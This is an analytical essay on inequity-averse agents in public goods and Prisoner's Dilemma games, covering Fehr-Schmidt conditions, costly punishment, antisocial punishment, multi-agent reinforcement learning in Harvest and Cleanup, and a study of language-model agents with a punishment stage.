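How much an inequity-averse agent contributes depends on what the others contribute. Every player in the public goods game gets the same amount back from the pot, so the gap between two players' earnings is the difference between what they put in. Each unit an agent contributes lowers its earnings relative to everyone else's, and whether that raises or lowers its score depends on who was ahead.

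### What each penalty does

Suppose an agent is considering putting in one more unit. The unit costs it 1 − m, as it would cost any player. If another player is giving more than the agent, the agent is ahead of that player, and the extra unit shrinks the lead and reduces the agent's guilt. If the other player is giving the same or less, the extra unit leaves the agent behind, or further behind, and increases its envy. Let s be the share of the other players who are giving more than the agent. The agent contributes the unit if

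$$\beta s - \alpha(1-s) \ge 1-m$$

Only guilt can make the left side positive. Guilt has the most effect when everyone else gives more, so that s = 1, and the condition then requires beta to be at least 1 − m, or 0.6 in the running example. Fehr and Schmidt prove that a player whose beta is below this threshold contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Even substantial guilt can therefore have no effect on behavior. An agent with beta = 0.5 would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over in a two-player game, but in the running example it contributes nothing, like a selfish agent.

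Envy only subtracts from the left side. An agent with beta = 0 never contributes, however large its alpha, and a larger alpha makes a guilty agent less willing to contribute. Envy alone can't produce cooperation unless the agent has some way to lower the others' rewards, which the basic game doesn't provide. Similarly, when Hughes and colleagues trained agents on Cleanup, guilt increased contributions and envy didn't, even though agents in that game can fine each other.

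### How many free-riders a contributor tolerates

Now suppose that k of the n players free-ride and all the others contribute everything. One of the contributors considers holding back a unit. This saves it 1 − m in material reward. It also brings the contributor closer to the k free-riders, who make up k/(n − 1) of the other players, so its envy falls by alpha times that share. But it puts the contributor ahead of everyone who is still contributing, so its guilt rises by beta times the remaining share. It keeps contributing if the added guilt at least cancels the two savings:

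$$\beta\left(1-\frac{k}{n-1}\right) \ge (1-m) + \alpha\,\frac{k}{n-1}$$

Collecting the terms in k gives Fehr and Schmidt's condition:

$$\frac{k}{n-1} \le \frac{m+\beta-1}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The right side is the largest share of free-riders that the contributor tolerates. With alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9 in the running example, this limit is 0.3/1.9, or about 0.16. One free-rider among the four other players is a share of 0.25, which exceeds the limit. With alpha = 0 and the same beta, the limit is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, so the contributor tolerates one free-rider but not two.

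| Free-riders among the other four | Score if it contributes (alpha = 1) | Score if it contributes (alpha = 0) | Score if it contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.6 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.18 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The last column is the same for both agents because a player that contributes nothing is never behind anyone, so its alpha doesn't matter.

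Each contributor who stops becomes another free-rider to those who remain. With alpha = 1 and one selfish player, the first of the four contributors gains about 0.18 by stopping, the second gains 0.65, and the last gains 1.6. All five players end up contributing nothing, and the collective return falls from 9 to 5. Four altruists with w = 0.5 beside the same free-rider would keep it at 9. With alpha = 0, the collective return is also 9 with one free-rider, but it falls to 5 with two, whereas altruists would keep it at 8.

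The collapse with one free-rider doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Fehr and Schmidt show that if alpha is at least as large as beta for every player, which they assume, contributions are zero whenever k/(n − 1) exceeds m/2. To see why, replace alpha with beta in the condition above. This can only make the right side larger, and it becomes

$$\frac{m+\beta-1}{2\beta} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1-m}{2\beta}$$

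This expression rises with beta, and beta is less than 1, so it always stays below m/2. In the running example m/2 is 0.2, and one free-rider in a group of five already exceeds that, being a quarter of each contributor's fellow players. Contributing unequal amounts doesn't get around the limit, because those who give the most are behind everyone who gives less, including partial contributors, and so have even more reason to cut back.

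A larger group can sustain contributions despite a free-rider if m stays the same. With alpha = 1, beta = 0.9 and m = 0.4, contributions can survive one free-rider in a group of eight or more. The limit depends on the share of free-riders, so contributions in a group of a hundred can survive 15 of them but collapse at 16.

By their own scores, the four contributors in the running example would have been better off if they had all kept contributing despite the free-rider. Each scores 1.35 if all four contribute and 1.0 if none do. But each can get 1.53 by being the only one of them to stop, so the four face a social dilemma among themselves. They prefer all four contributing to none contributing for any alpha below 2.4. Above that, they dislike being behind the free-rider enough to prefer that nobody contributes.

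Withdrawing also hurts contributors, because each unit held back takes 0.4 from every other player. Suppose a group has one free-rider, three altruists with w = 0.5, and one inequity-averse agent with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9. The inequity-averse agent sees one free-rider among the other four and stops contributing, while the altruists continue. It now earns 2.2, the same as the free-rider, while the altruists support both of them and earn 1.2 each.

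### Nobody contributing is always stable

A group in which every agent is inequity-averse can also end up contributing nothing. If nobody else contributes, an agent that puts in its whole endowment gets 0.4 back and falls 1 behind each of the others, so it scores 0.4 − alpha. If it contributes nothing, it scores 1. The second score is higher for every alpha and beta, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

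So does every level in between. With alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9, an agent in the running example does best by matching the smallest contribution among the other four. While all four are giving more than it does, another unit relieves 0.9 of guilt and costs 0.6. Once the agent draws level with the lowest giver, another unit relieves guilt towards at most three players and adds envy towards the fourth, so the net benefit is at most 0.425, less than the cost of 0.6. With alpha = 0 and the same beta, the agent matches the second-smallest contribution instead.

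Five agents with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9 can therefore settle at any common level of contributions, where none of them gains by changing its contribution alone. Two groups with identical preferences could end up with collective returns of 10 and 5. All of the agents would prefer 10, since neither outcome is unequal and each agent earns twice as much. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players in a related game would converge on full contributions, because that outcome is symmetric and gives the group the most. That seems plausible for people who can reason about the game or talk to each other.

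It is less plausible for agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose the other four are still exploring, and each contributes a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9 then does best to contribute about 0.16, and an agent with alpha = 0 about 0.33. If every agent adjusts this way, each finds the others giving less and cuts its own contribution again. An altruist with w = 0.5 would give its whole endowment from the start.

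### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the need for trust

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an inequity-averse agent that cooperates with a known defector gets 0 and is 5 behind, so it scores −5 times alpha. If it defects, it scores 1. It therefore never cooperates with a known defector, whatever its alpha and beta, whereas an altruist does so once w reaches 1/4. Against a known cooperator, the agent scores 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5 times beta by defecting, so it cooperates if beta is at least 0.4. An agent with enough guilt copies its partner's move, as tit-for-tat does, but tit-for-tat needs more than one round.

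This can deter free-riding if the partner has to move first. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a selfish first mover facing such an agent should cooperate, because cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. They cite two laboratory studies from the 1990s in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously. Second movers in these studies often returned cooperation but almost never cooperated with a defector.

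The same thing can happen in the public goods game. Suppose a selfish player chooses first and the four agents with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9 see its choice. If it gives nothing, they give nothing either, and it earns 1. If it gives everything, they may all do the same, and it earns 2. It therefore has a reason to contribute if it expects them to coordinate on the better outcome. With four altruists, it would earn 2.6 by giving nothing, so it would have no such reason.

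When everyone moves at once, the agent has to rely on its expectations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating with a cooperator gains the agent 5 times beta minus 2, compared with defecting, and cooperating with a defector loses it 1 plus 5 times alpha. So it cooperates if

$$q\,(5\beta-2) \ge (1-q)(1+5\alpha)$$

With beta = 0.9 and alpha = 1, the agent cooperates only if it is at least 71 percent sure that its partner will too. With alpha = 0, it needs to be only 29 percent sure. Envy (alpha) makes no difference when the partner is certain to cooperate, but it raises the agent's loss from 1 to 6 if it cooperates and the partner defects.

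The public goods game has similar thresholds. If each of the other players gives everything or nothing, the agent's gain from contributing rises by the same amount with each additional contributor, so its decision depends only on the share of the others it expects to contribute. In the running example, an agent with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9 contributes if it expects at least 84 percent of the others to do so, while an agent with alpha = 0 and the same beta contributes if it expects at least 67 percent to.

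### Beliefs about other people's preferences

An agent that can't see its partner's move has to judge what kind of partner it has. Hashidate studies this problem mainly for altruists and then extends it to inequity aversion. Each player knows its own alpha and beta but has only a belief about the other's. The other player's choice also depends on that player's own beliefs.

Suppose that some members of a large population have alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9, the rest are selfish, and everybody knows the proportions. Players meet at random for one round of the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma. The selfish players always defect, so the probability that a partner cooperates can't be higher than the share of inequity-averse players. If that share is 60 percent, no one cooperates. Even two inequity-averse players will both defect and earn 1 each, although both would have preferred to cooperate and earn 3. If the share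 is 80 percent, the inequity-averse players can all cooperate, even though a fifth of their partners will exploit them. Everyone may still defect in that case, because inequity-averse players defect if they expect their partners to. Cooperation is possible only if the share is at least about 71 percent, or 29 percent if the inequity-averse players feel no envy (alpha = 0).

More trust always makes an inequity-averse agent more willing to cooperate, provided it has enough guilt to cooperate at all, but it makes an altruist with w = 0.5 less willing in the same game. Hashidate argues that full cooperation and full defection can both be outcomes only in games where fear outweighs greed. That restriction makes sense for altruists, but inequity-averse players can also have both outcomes in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, where greed is larger.

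Some of Hashidate's other results on inequity aversion are wrong. In one, two players with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.1 always cooperate in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. But each would score 4.5 by defecting against a cooperator and only 3 by cooperating, and would also do better by defecting against a defector, so both defect. In a numerical example meant to show that cooperation and defection can coexist, beta ranges from 0 to 3, although the model requires beta to be less than 1. If beta is instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the same payoffs and spread of alpha, everybody defects in the only equilibrium left.

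Hashidate also argues that cooperation depends on how much players trust their own beliefs. A player who suspects that its estimate is wrong may guard against the worst case by assuming that its partner feels less guilt and more envy than it estimates. An inequity-averse agent that estimates a 75 percent chance of cooperation but acts as if the chance were 65 percent will defect, even if 75 percent was correct. For altruists, the argument gets the direction of the effect wrong in the games Hashidate applies it to, where greed outweighs fear. According to the paper's own cut-off formula, altruists in those games are more willing to cooperate when they expect less cooperation.

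### How people compare

People's behavior in public goods games is closer to inequity aversion than to unconditional altruism. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked subjects in a one-shot game how much they would give at different levels of the others' contributions. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave, and about a third were free-riders. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that conditional cooperation contradicts models of altruism and warm-glow giving, which imply that a person gives the same amount in the linear game whatever the others give.

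If a third of a population are free-riders, a random group of five has about a 13 percent chance of containing none. If every group had exactly that share of free-riders, Fehr and Schmidt's limit of m/2 would rule out contributions unless m were above 2/3. In most of the experiments they survey, m was 0.5 or less.

Contributions in these experiments usually fade over several rounds instead of collapsing at once. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model can't explain how play changes over time, since it describes only where players end up. A common explanation of the decline is that conditional cooperators respond to what they saw in the previous round. Suppose one of five players free-rides, while the other four start by giving everything and then match the average their groupmates gave in the round before. Each of the four sees three contributors and one free-rider, so their contributions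 shrink by a quarter every round, to 75% of their endowment, then 56%, and less than 8% by the tenth round. Agents with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9 who expected the previous round to repeat itself would all stop contributing in the second round. People who match the average withdraw more slowly, so they subsidize the free-rider for longer.

Fehr and Schmidt tested their model by estimating the distribution of alpha and beta in the population and applying the estimates to other games. They used results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Based on these results, they assumed that 40 percent of people have a beta of 0.6, while the rest have 0.25 or 0. In a typical public goods experiment, with four players and m = 0.5, contributions can be sustained only if all four players are in the 40 percent.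 The chance of that is about 2.6 percent, so the model predicts that nearly everyone will contribute nothing. In the final round, 73 percent of players contributed nothing. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that some of the other players' contributions may be random error.

The model also fits the effect of m well. In two experiments by Mark Isaac and James Walker that Fehr and Schmidt include, 83 percent of subjects gave nothing in the final round at m = 0.3, compared with 57 percent at m = 0.75. Altruism predicts less free-riding at higher m too, so this isn't evidence for one preference over the other.

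The same estimates do much worse for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Hashidate cites an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues (2016) that raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and held the other payoffs fixed (7 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector). Cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, nobody with accurate beliefs should cooperate at any of these rewards. Even when mutual cooperation pays 6, players with beta = 0.6 need to be at least 73 percent sure that their partner will cooperate, and those with beta = 0.25 at least 89 percent sure. The remaining 30 percent of players always defect, so cooperation could never exceed 70 percent, which is too low to justify cooperating. Either the subjects were too optimistic about each other, or many of them cared about something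 other than inequality, such as the total payoff.

None of this tests whether the model describes individuals, because Fehr and Schmidt compared different groups of subjects in different games. A person who rejects unfair offers in the ultimatum game might still free-ride in a public goods game, and the population averages would look the same. Fehr and Schmidt proposed estimating each person's alpha and beta in one game and checking whether the estimates predict that person's behavior in another. Hashidate cites Morten Hedegaard and colleagues (2021), who found that people's preferences over how money is distributed are stable across games and over time. The model requires this stability, but people could have stable preferences that don't fit its two penalties.

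## Punishment by agents that dislike being behind

In the basic public goods game, a larger alpha, the penalty for being behind, only makes an agent quicker to stop contributing. If agents can fine each other, an envious agent can punish the free-rider without hurting those who still contribute. A larger alpha then makes that agent more willing to pay to punish, and a free-rider that expects a fine has a reason to contribute.

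### What a fine is worth to the agent that imposes it

Suppose an agent can take one unit of reward from a free-rider by giving up c of its own. This lowers an unconditional altruist's score by c + w, because the altruist loses c and also counts the free-rider's loss with weight w. At c = 0.5 and w = 0.5, the altruist's score falls by 1, while a selfish agent's falls by only 0.5. Altruists are therefore even less inclined than selfish agents to punish free-riders.

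An altruist that looks ahead may still use a fine to change what a free-rider does later. In the running example, a free-rider gains 0.6 per round by not contributing, so a fine of 0.7 makes free-riding unprofitable. If four altruists with w = 0.5 split the fine, each one's score falls by about 0.57 in that round, compared with 2.3 for a one-round strike. It then rises by 0.7 in every later round in which the free-rider contributes. But the threat of a fine, like the threat of a strike, isn't credible if everybody knows which round is the last.

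An envious agent gains from the fine itself, so it will punish even in the last round. In a two-player game, it punishes if c is less than alpha/(1 + alpha), which is 0.5 when alpha is 1.

Fining is harder to justify in a larger group. Each unit of the free-rider's lead costs the agent only alpha/(n − 1), and paying for a fine puts the agent behind every contributor who doesn't pay. A lone punisher in a group of five closes the gap with the free-rider by 1 − c for each unit it removes, but falls c behind each of the other three players. Its score changes by

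$$\frac{\alpha}{4}(1-4c) - c$$

With alpha = 1, this is positive only if c is below 0.125.

### When the threat is credible

Punishing is easier in company, and Fehr and Schmidt work out by how much. Let p be the number of agents willing to punish. Suppose that they fine a single free-rider until it is level with them, while the remaining players contribute but don't punish. A punisher that takes one unit less from the free-rider saves c and is less far behind these bystanders. But it leaves the free-rider ahead, which adds envy, and it moves ahead of its fellow punishers, which adds guilt. Each punisher carries out its share of the fine if

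$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(n-1)(1+\alpha) - (p-1)(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Each punisher also needs a beta of at least 1 − m, because otherwise it wouldn't contribute in the first place.

For a single punisher, p − 1 is zero, so the limit on c is alpha/((n − 1)(1 + alpha)). In a group of five, this limit is always below 0.25, so no agent punishes alone if removing one unit costs it a quarter of a unit or more, however envious it is. With four punishers in a group of five, the limit is alpha/(4 + alpha − 3 × beta). The table gives the highest cost per unit at which agents with a beta of 0.9 will punish a free-rider.

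| Punishers (p) in a group of five | Highest cost if alpha = 1 | Highest cost if alpha = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.392 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.755 |

Four agents with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9 would fine the free-rider only if fining cost less than 0.435 per unit. At a cost of 0.5, they would need an alpha above 1.3. With alpha = 1 but no guilt (beta = 0), the cost limit for four punishers falls to 0.2, because an agent that left the fining to the others would no longer mind getting ahead of them.

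The limits are the same if the players who don't punish are free-riders instead of contributors, since a punisher dislikes being behind a free-rider as much as being behind a contributor. Three punishers with alpha = 1 will fine two free-riders if c is below 0.238. Without fines, these punishers would stop contributing if there were even one free-rider.

If the threat of punishment is credible, the agents don't need to carry it out. Suppose c is 0.2 and one of the five players considers free-riding. Each of the other four would take 0.26 from the free-rider and pay 0.05 to do so, and all five would finish at about 1.55. The free-rider would have earned 2 by contributing, so even a selfish player contributes. But as in the game without fines, any common level of contributions is stable, including zero.

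Fehr and Schmidt applied their condition to groups of four with m = 0.4 and a cost of about 0.2. Using the same estimates of how alpha and beta vary among people as in the game without punishment, they found that about 61 percent of randomly drawn groups would contain enough punishers. One person with alpha = 4 is enough at this cost, as are two with alpha = 1. Many later experiments have used a cost of one-third. No one in a group of four punishes alone at that cost, and the same estimates imply that only about 20 percent of groups would have enough punishers.

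### Fining contributors who don't punish

Fehr and Schmidt's punishers fine only the free-rider, but Thöni (2013), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, shows that this is not always their best choice. Once a lone punisher has paid to fine the free-rider, it is behind the contributors who did not pay to punish. It dislikes this gap for the same reason it disliked the free-rider's lead, so it fines them as well. In the running example, a lone punisher with alpha = 1, beta = 0.9 and a cost of 0.1 per unit has the following options.

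| The punisher fines | Punisher earns | Each of the other three contributors earns | Free-rider earns | Punisher's score | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.35 | 9.00 |
| Only the free-rider | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 7.78 |
| Everybody else | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 7.17 |

Thöni gives a more extreme example, with three players who each start with 20 tokens, m = 0.5, and fines that cost the punisher one-third of a token for each token removed. Two players contribute everything and have 20 tokens each before any fines, while the third free-rides and has 40. One of the contributors has alpha = 4 and does best by spending all 20 of its tokens on fines, taking 20 from the other contributor and 40 from the free-rider. All three players end up with nothing, and the punisher's score rises from −20 to 0.

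With more than one punisher, fining only the free-rider can also be stable. In another of Thöni's examples, two punishers with alpha = 4 face one free-rider and one contributor who doesn't punish. If each punisher expects the other to fine only the free-rider, neither gains by also fining the contributor. But both would score higher if they fined the contributor together, so the contributor is safe only as long as the punishers don't coordinate.

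Who gets fined also depends on what agents compare their own reward with. In some rival models, they compare it with the group average. Fehr and Schmidt point out that such an agent has no reason to single out the free-rider, because fining a fellow contributor lowers the average by the same amount.

### Altruists who leave the punishing to others

Punishment is also a shared good. If a fine persuades the free-rider to contribute, every other player gains 0.4 per round, including those who didn't help pay for the fine. Unconditional altruists contribute to the original good but not to this one, so they free-ride on the agents that punish. In the table above, if the three other contributors are altruists and the punisher fines only the free-rider, each altruist finishes the round 0.11 ahead of the punisher.

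Altruists can also weaken the threat of punishment until it fails. Suppose a group has one selfish player, fines cost 0.2 per unit, and the other four players are a mix of altruists with w = 0.5 and envious agents with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9. At this cost, the envious agents punish only if there are at least three of them. With fewer, they stop contributing because the selfish player does. The table assumes that the group reaches full contributions whenever the threat makes that possible.

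| Altruists | Envious agents | Do the envious agents punish? | Each altruist earns | Each envious agent earns | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Yes | – | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | No | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 1.6 | – | 9 |

Replacing one envious agent with an altruist does no harm, since three punishers are enough. Replacing a second removes the threat of punishment, and the altruists then support three players who contribute nothing and earn only 0.8 each themselves, less than if nobody had contributed. Adding more altruists raises the collective return, but never back to 10. The economists Sung-Ha Hwang and Samuel Bowles have similarly argued that altruism can reduce cooperation by weakening the motive to punish.

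The altruists can't fix this within a single round. They would all be better off materially if they joined in the fining, but at this cost each unit taken from the free-rider lowers an altruist's own score by 0.7. A designer who wants altruistic agents to help enforce cooperation would need to change their preferences or make them look ahead.

### Whom people punish, and why

Fehr and Schmidt developed their condition partly to explain an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which the same subjects played the public goods game with and without a punishment stage. In the final round, most subjects contributed almost nothing when they couldn't punish, but about 80 percent contributed everything when they could. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, report that subjects punished free-riders heavily even though it cost them money and brought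 them no material benefit. Free-riders received more punishment the further they fell below the group's standard. Envious agents would punish this way because a larger shortfall puts the free-rider further ahead of them.

The price of punishment also matters, as the condition implies. *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) varied how much income each unit of punishment removed. Subjects contributed more when punishment removed more, and they contributed almost everything when it was cheap relative to its effect. Below a certain effectiveness, contributions decayed as they do without punishment, and the option to punish could leave groups worse off.

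However, people punish more than the theory predicts. Thöni reanalyzed data from a 2002 experiment by Fehr and Gächter, in which 120 subjects played six rounds in groups of four and never met the same person twice. Subjects could pay one token to remove three from another player, and they punished somebody in 57 percent of their decisions. Under Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, at most 40 percent of people would punish anyone at that price, whatever they expected the others to do. The rest have an alpha of 0.5 or less, so closing the gap is never worth the cost to them.

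A 2005 experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, which Thöni describes, gives stronger evidence that people punish for reasons other than envy. Subjects played Prisoner's Dilemma games in which punishing cost either one-third of what the target lost or the same amount. When the punisher loses as much as the target, the gap between them stays the same, so an envious agent never punishes. Cooperators punished defectors even then. Defectors punished cooperators only at the lower cost, so they were probably trying to get further ahead, whereas the cooperators seem to have wanted to hurt the defectors.

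Antisocial punishment is the punishment of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. In some places it is common enough to undo the benefits of punishing free-riders. Thöni shows that an envious agent might punish this way, but only if it also punishes someone who earns more than it does, so the top earner never would. He tested whether people follow this pattern.

In the 2002 data, envy fits the punishment of free-riders better than it fits antisocial punishment. Of the 720 decisions, 105 included antisocial punishment, and in 79 of these the subject punished no free-rider. The top earners in each group removed an average of 1.60 tokens from each groupmate who had earned no more than they had, compared with 0.43 tokens for other subjects. Subjects who contributed a middling amount punished free-riders most, perhaps because they had more money left to spend than the highest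 contributors did.

Thöni also examined data that he, Benedikt Herrmann and Simon Gächter had published in 2008, from 1,120 subjects in 16 cities who played ten rounds in fixed groups. Antisocial punishment varied widely between cities. In Boston, top earners took an average of 0.26 tokens from each groupmate who had earned no more than they had, while in Athens they took 4.03. Where antisocial punishment was frequent, subjects earned less than in the game without punishment. In every city, more than half of antisocial punishments came without any punishment of a free-rider.

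Revenge probably explains part of the punishment of cooperators, since subjects punished them more after being punished in the previous round. A general wish to get ahead of everyone does not explain it well. In a group of four, a subject who spends one token to remove three gains two tokens relative to the target but loses one relative to each of the other two players, for no net gain. Thöni also suggests that some people enjoy destroying what others have.

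The findings about people do not carry over directly to agents built with Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Such an agent would not punish contributors for fun, and it would not take revenge, because its score depends only on current rewards and not on who fined whom. But if others left the fining to it, it might punish more contributors than a person would. People in the 2002 experiment also often left the fining to others. They punished someone who had contributed less than they had in only 47 percent of the cases where they could.

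### One shot in Harvest

The fining beam in Harvest takes much less from the punisher, relative to the target's loss, than any punishment in these experiments. A hit lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, so c is 0.02, far below the limit of 0.21 for a lone punisher with alpha = 5 in a group of five. An altruist with w = 0.5 would still lose 26 points of score from a hit, but an envious agent can easily gain.

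Take an agent with alpha = 5 and beta = 0. Suppose that one of the other four agents is d apples ahead of it in smoothed reward, the fading running total that the agents compare, and the other three are level with it. Before the shot, the agent's envy penalty is 5/4 of d. A hit puts the target far behind, which removes this penalty. But the shooter loses 1 in reward and also falls 1 behind each of the other three, which adds an envy penalty of 3.75. Its score changes by

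$$1.25\,d - 1 - 3.75$$

Firing raises the shooter's score if the target's lead, d, is more than 3.8 apples. At a lead of 4, the shooter's score rises by 0.25 and the group loses 51 units of reward.

This calculation counts only the shooter's score on the step when it fires. The shot continues to affect smoothed rewards on later steps, but the shooter loses 1 reward only once, so counting those steps would lower the threshold towards 3 apples. The calculation also leaves out any change in the target's later behavior, which is the only way the group could benefit from the shot.

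Punishment is so wasteful here partly because of the size of the fine. Fehr and Schmidt's punishers stop once the free-rider is level with them, but the beam takes 50 from the target whether it was 4 apples ahead or 40. The threshold also doesn't depend on whether the target is overharvesting. If the other three agents were more than an apple behind the shooter, the shooter would gain by firing at anyone a single apple ahead of it.

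### Training envious agents in 2018

Hughes and colleagues trained agents with these preferences in 2018, when learning methods had not yet produced reliable cooperation in games of this kind with more than two players. Each of the five agents learned independently using A3C, a standard algorithm at the time, with the envy penalty added to its reward at every step. The researchers tried a range of values for the two penalties, and alpha = 5 and beta = 0.05 worked best. Using that beta in the one-step calculation raises the threshold for firing only slightly, to about 4.3 apples.

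Before turning to the dilemmas, they checked in a simpler game that envy could lead to spite. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one of which held twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button to destroy all the apples the other had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing by doing so, while selfish agents did not.

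In Harvest, groups of envious agents ate many more apples and earned a much higher collective return than groups of selfish agents. They also collected their apples later in the episode on average, which indicates that they were preserving the patches. One envious agent among five was enough. It fined the others when they overharvested, and the group learned to harvest sustainably. Guilt helped only a little in this game.

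Despite the improvement, the group's collective return was far below the number of apples it ate, largely because of fines. In Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, every player can foresee the punishment, so nobody is fined. Agents that learn by trial and error have to be punished some of the time before they learn to avoid it. Rewards in Harvest are also uneven from moment to moment, so an envious agent may keep firing even after the others have learned restraint.

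Hughes and colleagues attributed the benefit to timing. The damage from overharvesting appears long after the act, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the two. But an agent that overharvests gets ahead immediately, which gives an envious neighbor a reason to fine it right away. To test this, they delayed the envy penalty until some time after the others had pulled ahead, and the benefit disappeared. This supports their explanation, though it doesn't show that the fines went to the agents that overharvested.

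They gave two reasons why the fines might fall mostly on defectors. An agent that avoids the policing agent may leave more apples unpicked as a result. Agents that police others may also avoid shooting each other for fear of retaliation. Their mathematical analysis assumes that defectors are the main targets. But an envious agent responds to how far ahead another agent is, and an agent can get ahead without damaging any patch.

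Envy did not help in Cleanup. A fine can discourage an agent from staying among the apples, but the agent still has to discover by itself that it should clean the river. In Harvest, by contrast, an agent that learns to hold back is already cooperating. Envy also makes cleaning, which the other agents depend on, less attractive, because the agent at the river falls behind those who are eating and its envy penalty grows.

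Punishment would be riskier for agents that have to estimate each other's rewards, as they do in the 2026 Harvest experiments by Mohamed and colleagues. An envious agent that overestimates a neighbor's reward could fine it for a lead that doesn't exist, and with this beam such mistakes would cause large losses.

### Language models with a punishment stage

Punishment can also fail when agents have no explicit preference for fairness. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the public goods game with Qwen 2.5 language models of six sizes, in groups of four over ten rounds. Players had 20 tokens per round, m was 0.4, and a player could give up one token to remove three from another. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, adding the punishment stage raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With the language models, it lowered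 them at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

The last column in the table below shows how the punishment a model received changed with each additional token it contributed. A positive number means the models punished higher contributors more.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change in punishment received per token contributed |
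|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Three of the six model sizes punished higher contributors more, and only the largest clearly punished low contributors more. Unlike people, the models showed no sign of revenge, since how much punishment a model received in one round had almost no relation to how much it gave out in the next.

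Teo suggests that antisocial models react by reflex to whoever stands out, because the pattern already appears in the first round, before anyone has been punished. That is true of the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 7-billion model punished low contributors more in the first round and became antisocial only later. Teo treats the targeting results as tentative, since they also changed considerably with the wording of the prompt.

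It is unclear why contributions fell. The harshness of the word "punishment" is probably not the reason, because Teo tried four words for the sanction, including "fee" and "deduction", and none consistently raised or lowered contributions. Teo concludes that the economic cost of the sanctions is responsible, but the wording test doesn't establish that. Punishing the wrong players can't explain the whole effect either, since contributions fell most in the 3-billion model, which punished high and low contributors about equally.

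The comparison with people is also uneven. Human contributions usually decline without punishment, so a punishment stage can prevent that decline. The language models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, and they ended well above the human level even without punishment. They still had room to rise, since the 32-billion-parameter model finished at 8 tokens out of 20.

When Teo's software couldn't read a model's answer, it recorded that the model had punished nobody, so the models may have punished more than it recorded. Teo also tested only one family of models from 2024, which are small and old compared with current systems, so the result is weak evidence about how today's models would use fines. It does show that an option to punish need not produce cooperation among agents that already contribute, even when they direct the punishment at low contributors, as the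 32-billion-parameter model did.

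## Learning agents of each kind facing selfish ones

The calculations so far mostly show how a caring agent responds to a free-rider with a fixed strategy. In experiments with learning agents, both sides adapt. A selfish learner may learn to free-ride if its partners give no matter what it does, or to cooperate if they stop giving when it stops.

### Guilty agents in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues tested guilt, a penalty for earning more than others, in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean the river. When all five agents in a group had this penalty, two learned to clean large amounts of waste and the group earned a high collective return, without the heavy fines that envious agents imposed in Harvest. Groups of selfish agents never found such a solution.

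Guilt led to cooperation only when most of the group had it. The researchers write in one place that guilty agents must make up a large proportion of the group, and in another that every agent must be guilty. They conclude that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". In Harvest, by contrast, a single envious agent was enough to change the group's behavior.

A simplified model in the same paper helps to explain the difference. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns more, d, and that a share x of a large group cooperates. The group's average is then d − (d − c)x, so a defector is (d − c)x ahead of it. Guilt with weight beta lowers the defector's score by beta times that lead, and cooperating scores higher only if

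$$\beta x > 1$$

With beta = 2, guilt can change a defector's choice only if more than half the group is already cooperating. Otherwise, the defector isn't far enough ahead of the average.

The condition can hold only if beta is above 1, which is outside Fehr and Schmidt's limits. The trained agents did best with a beta of just 0.05, but that value understates the penalty for being ahead. Agents compare smoothed rewards, so an apple that puts an agent ahead reduces its reward a little on every step until the apple fades from the running total. If the total fades by 5 percent per step, the penalty for a one-apple lead adds up to 0.05 × 20, or about one apple.

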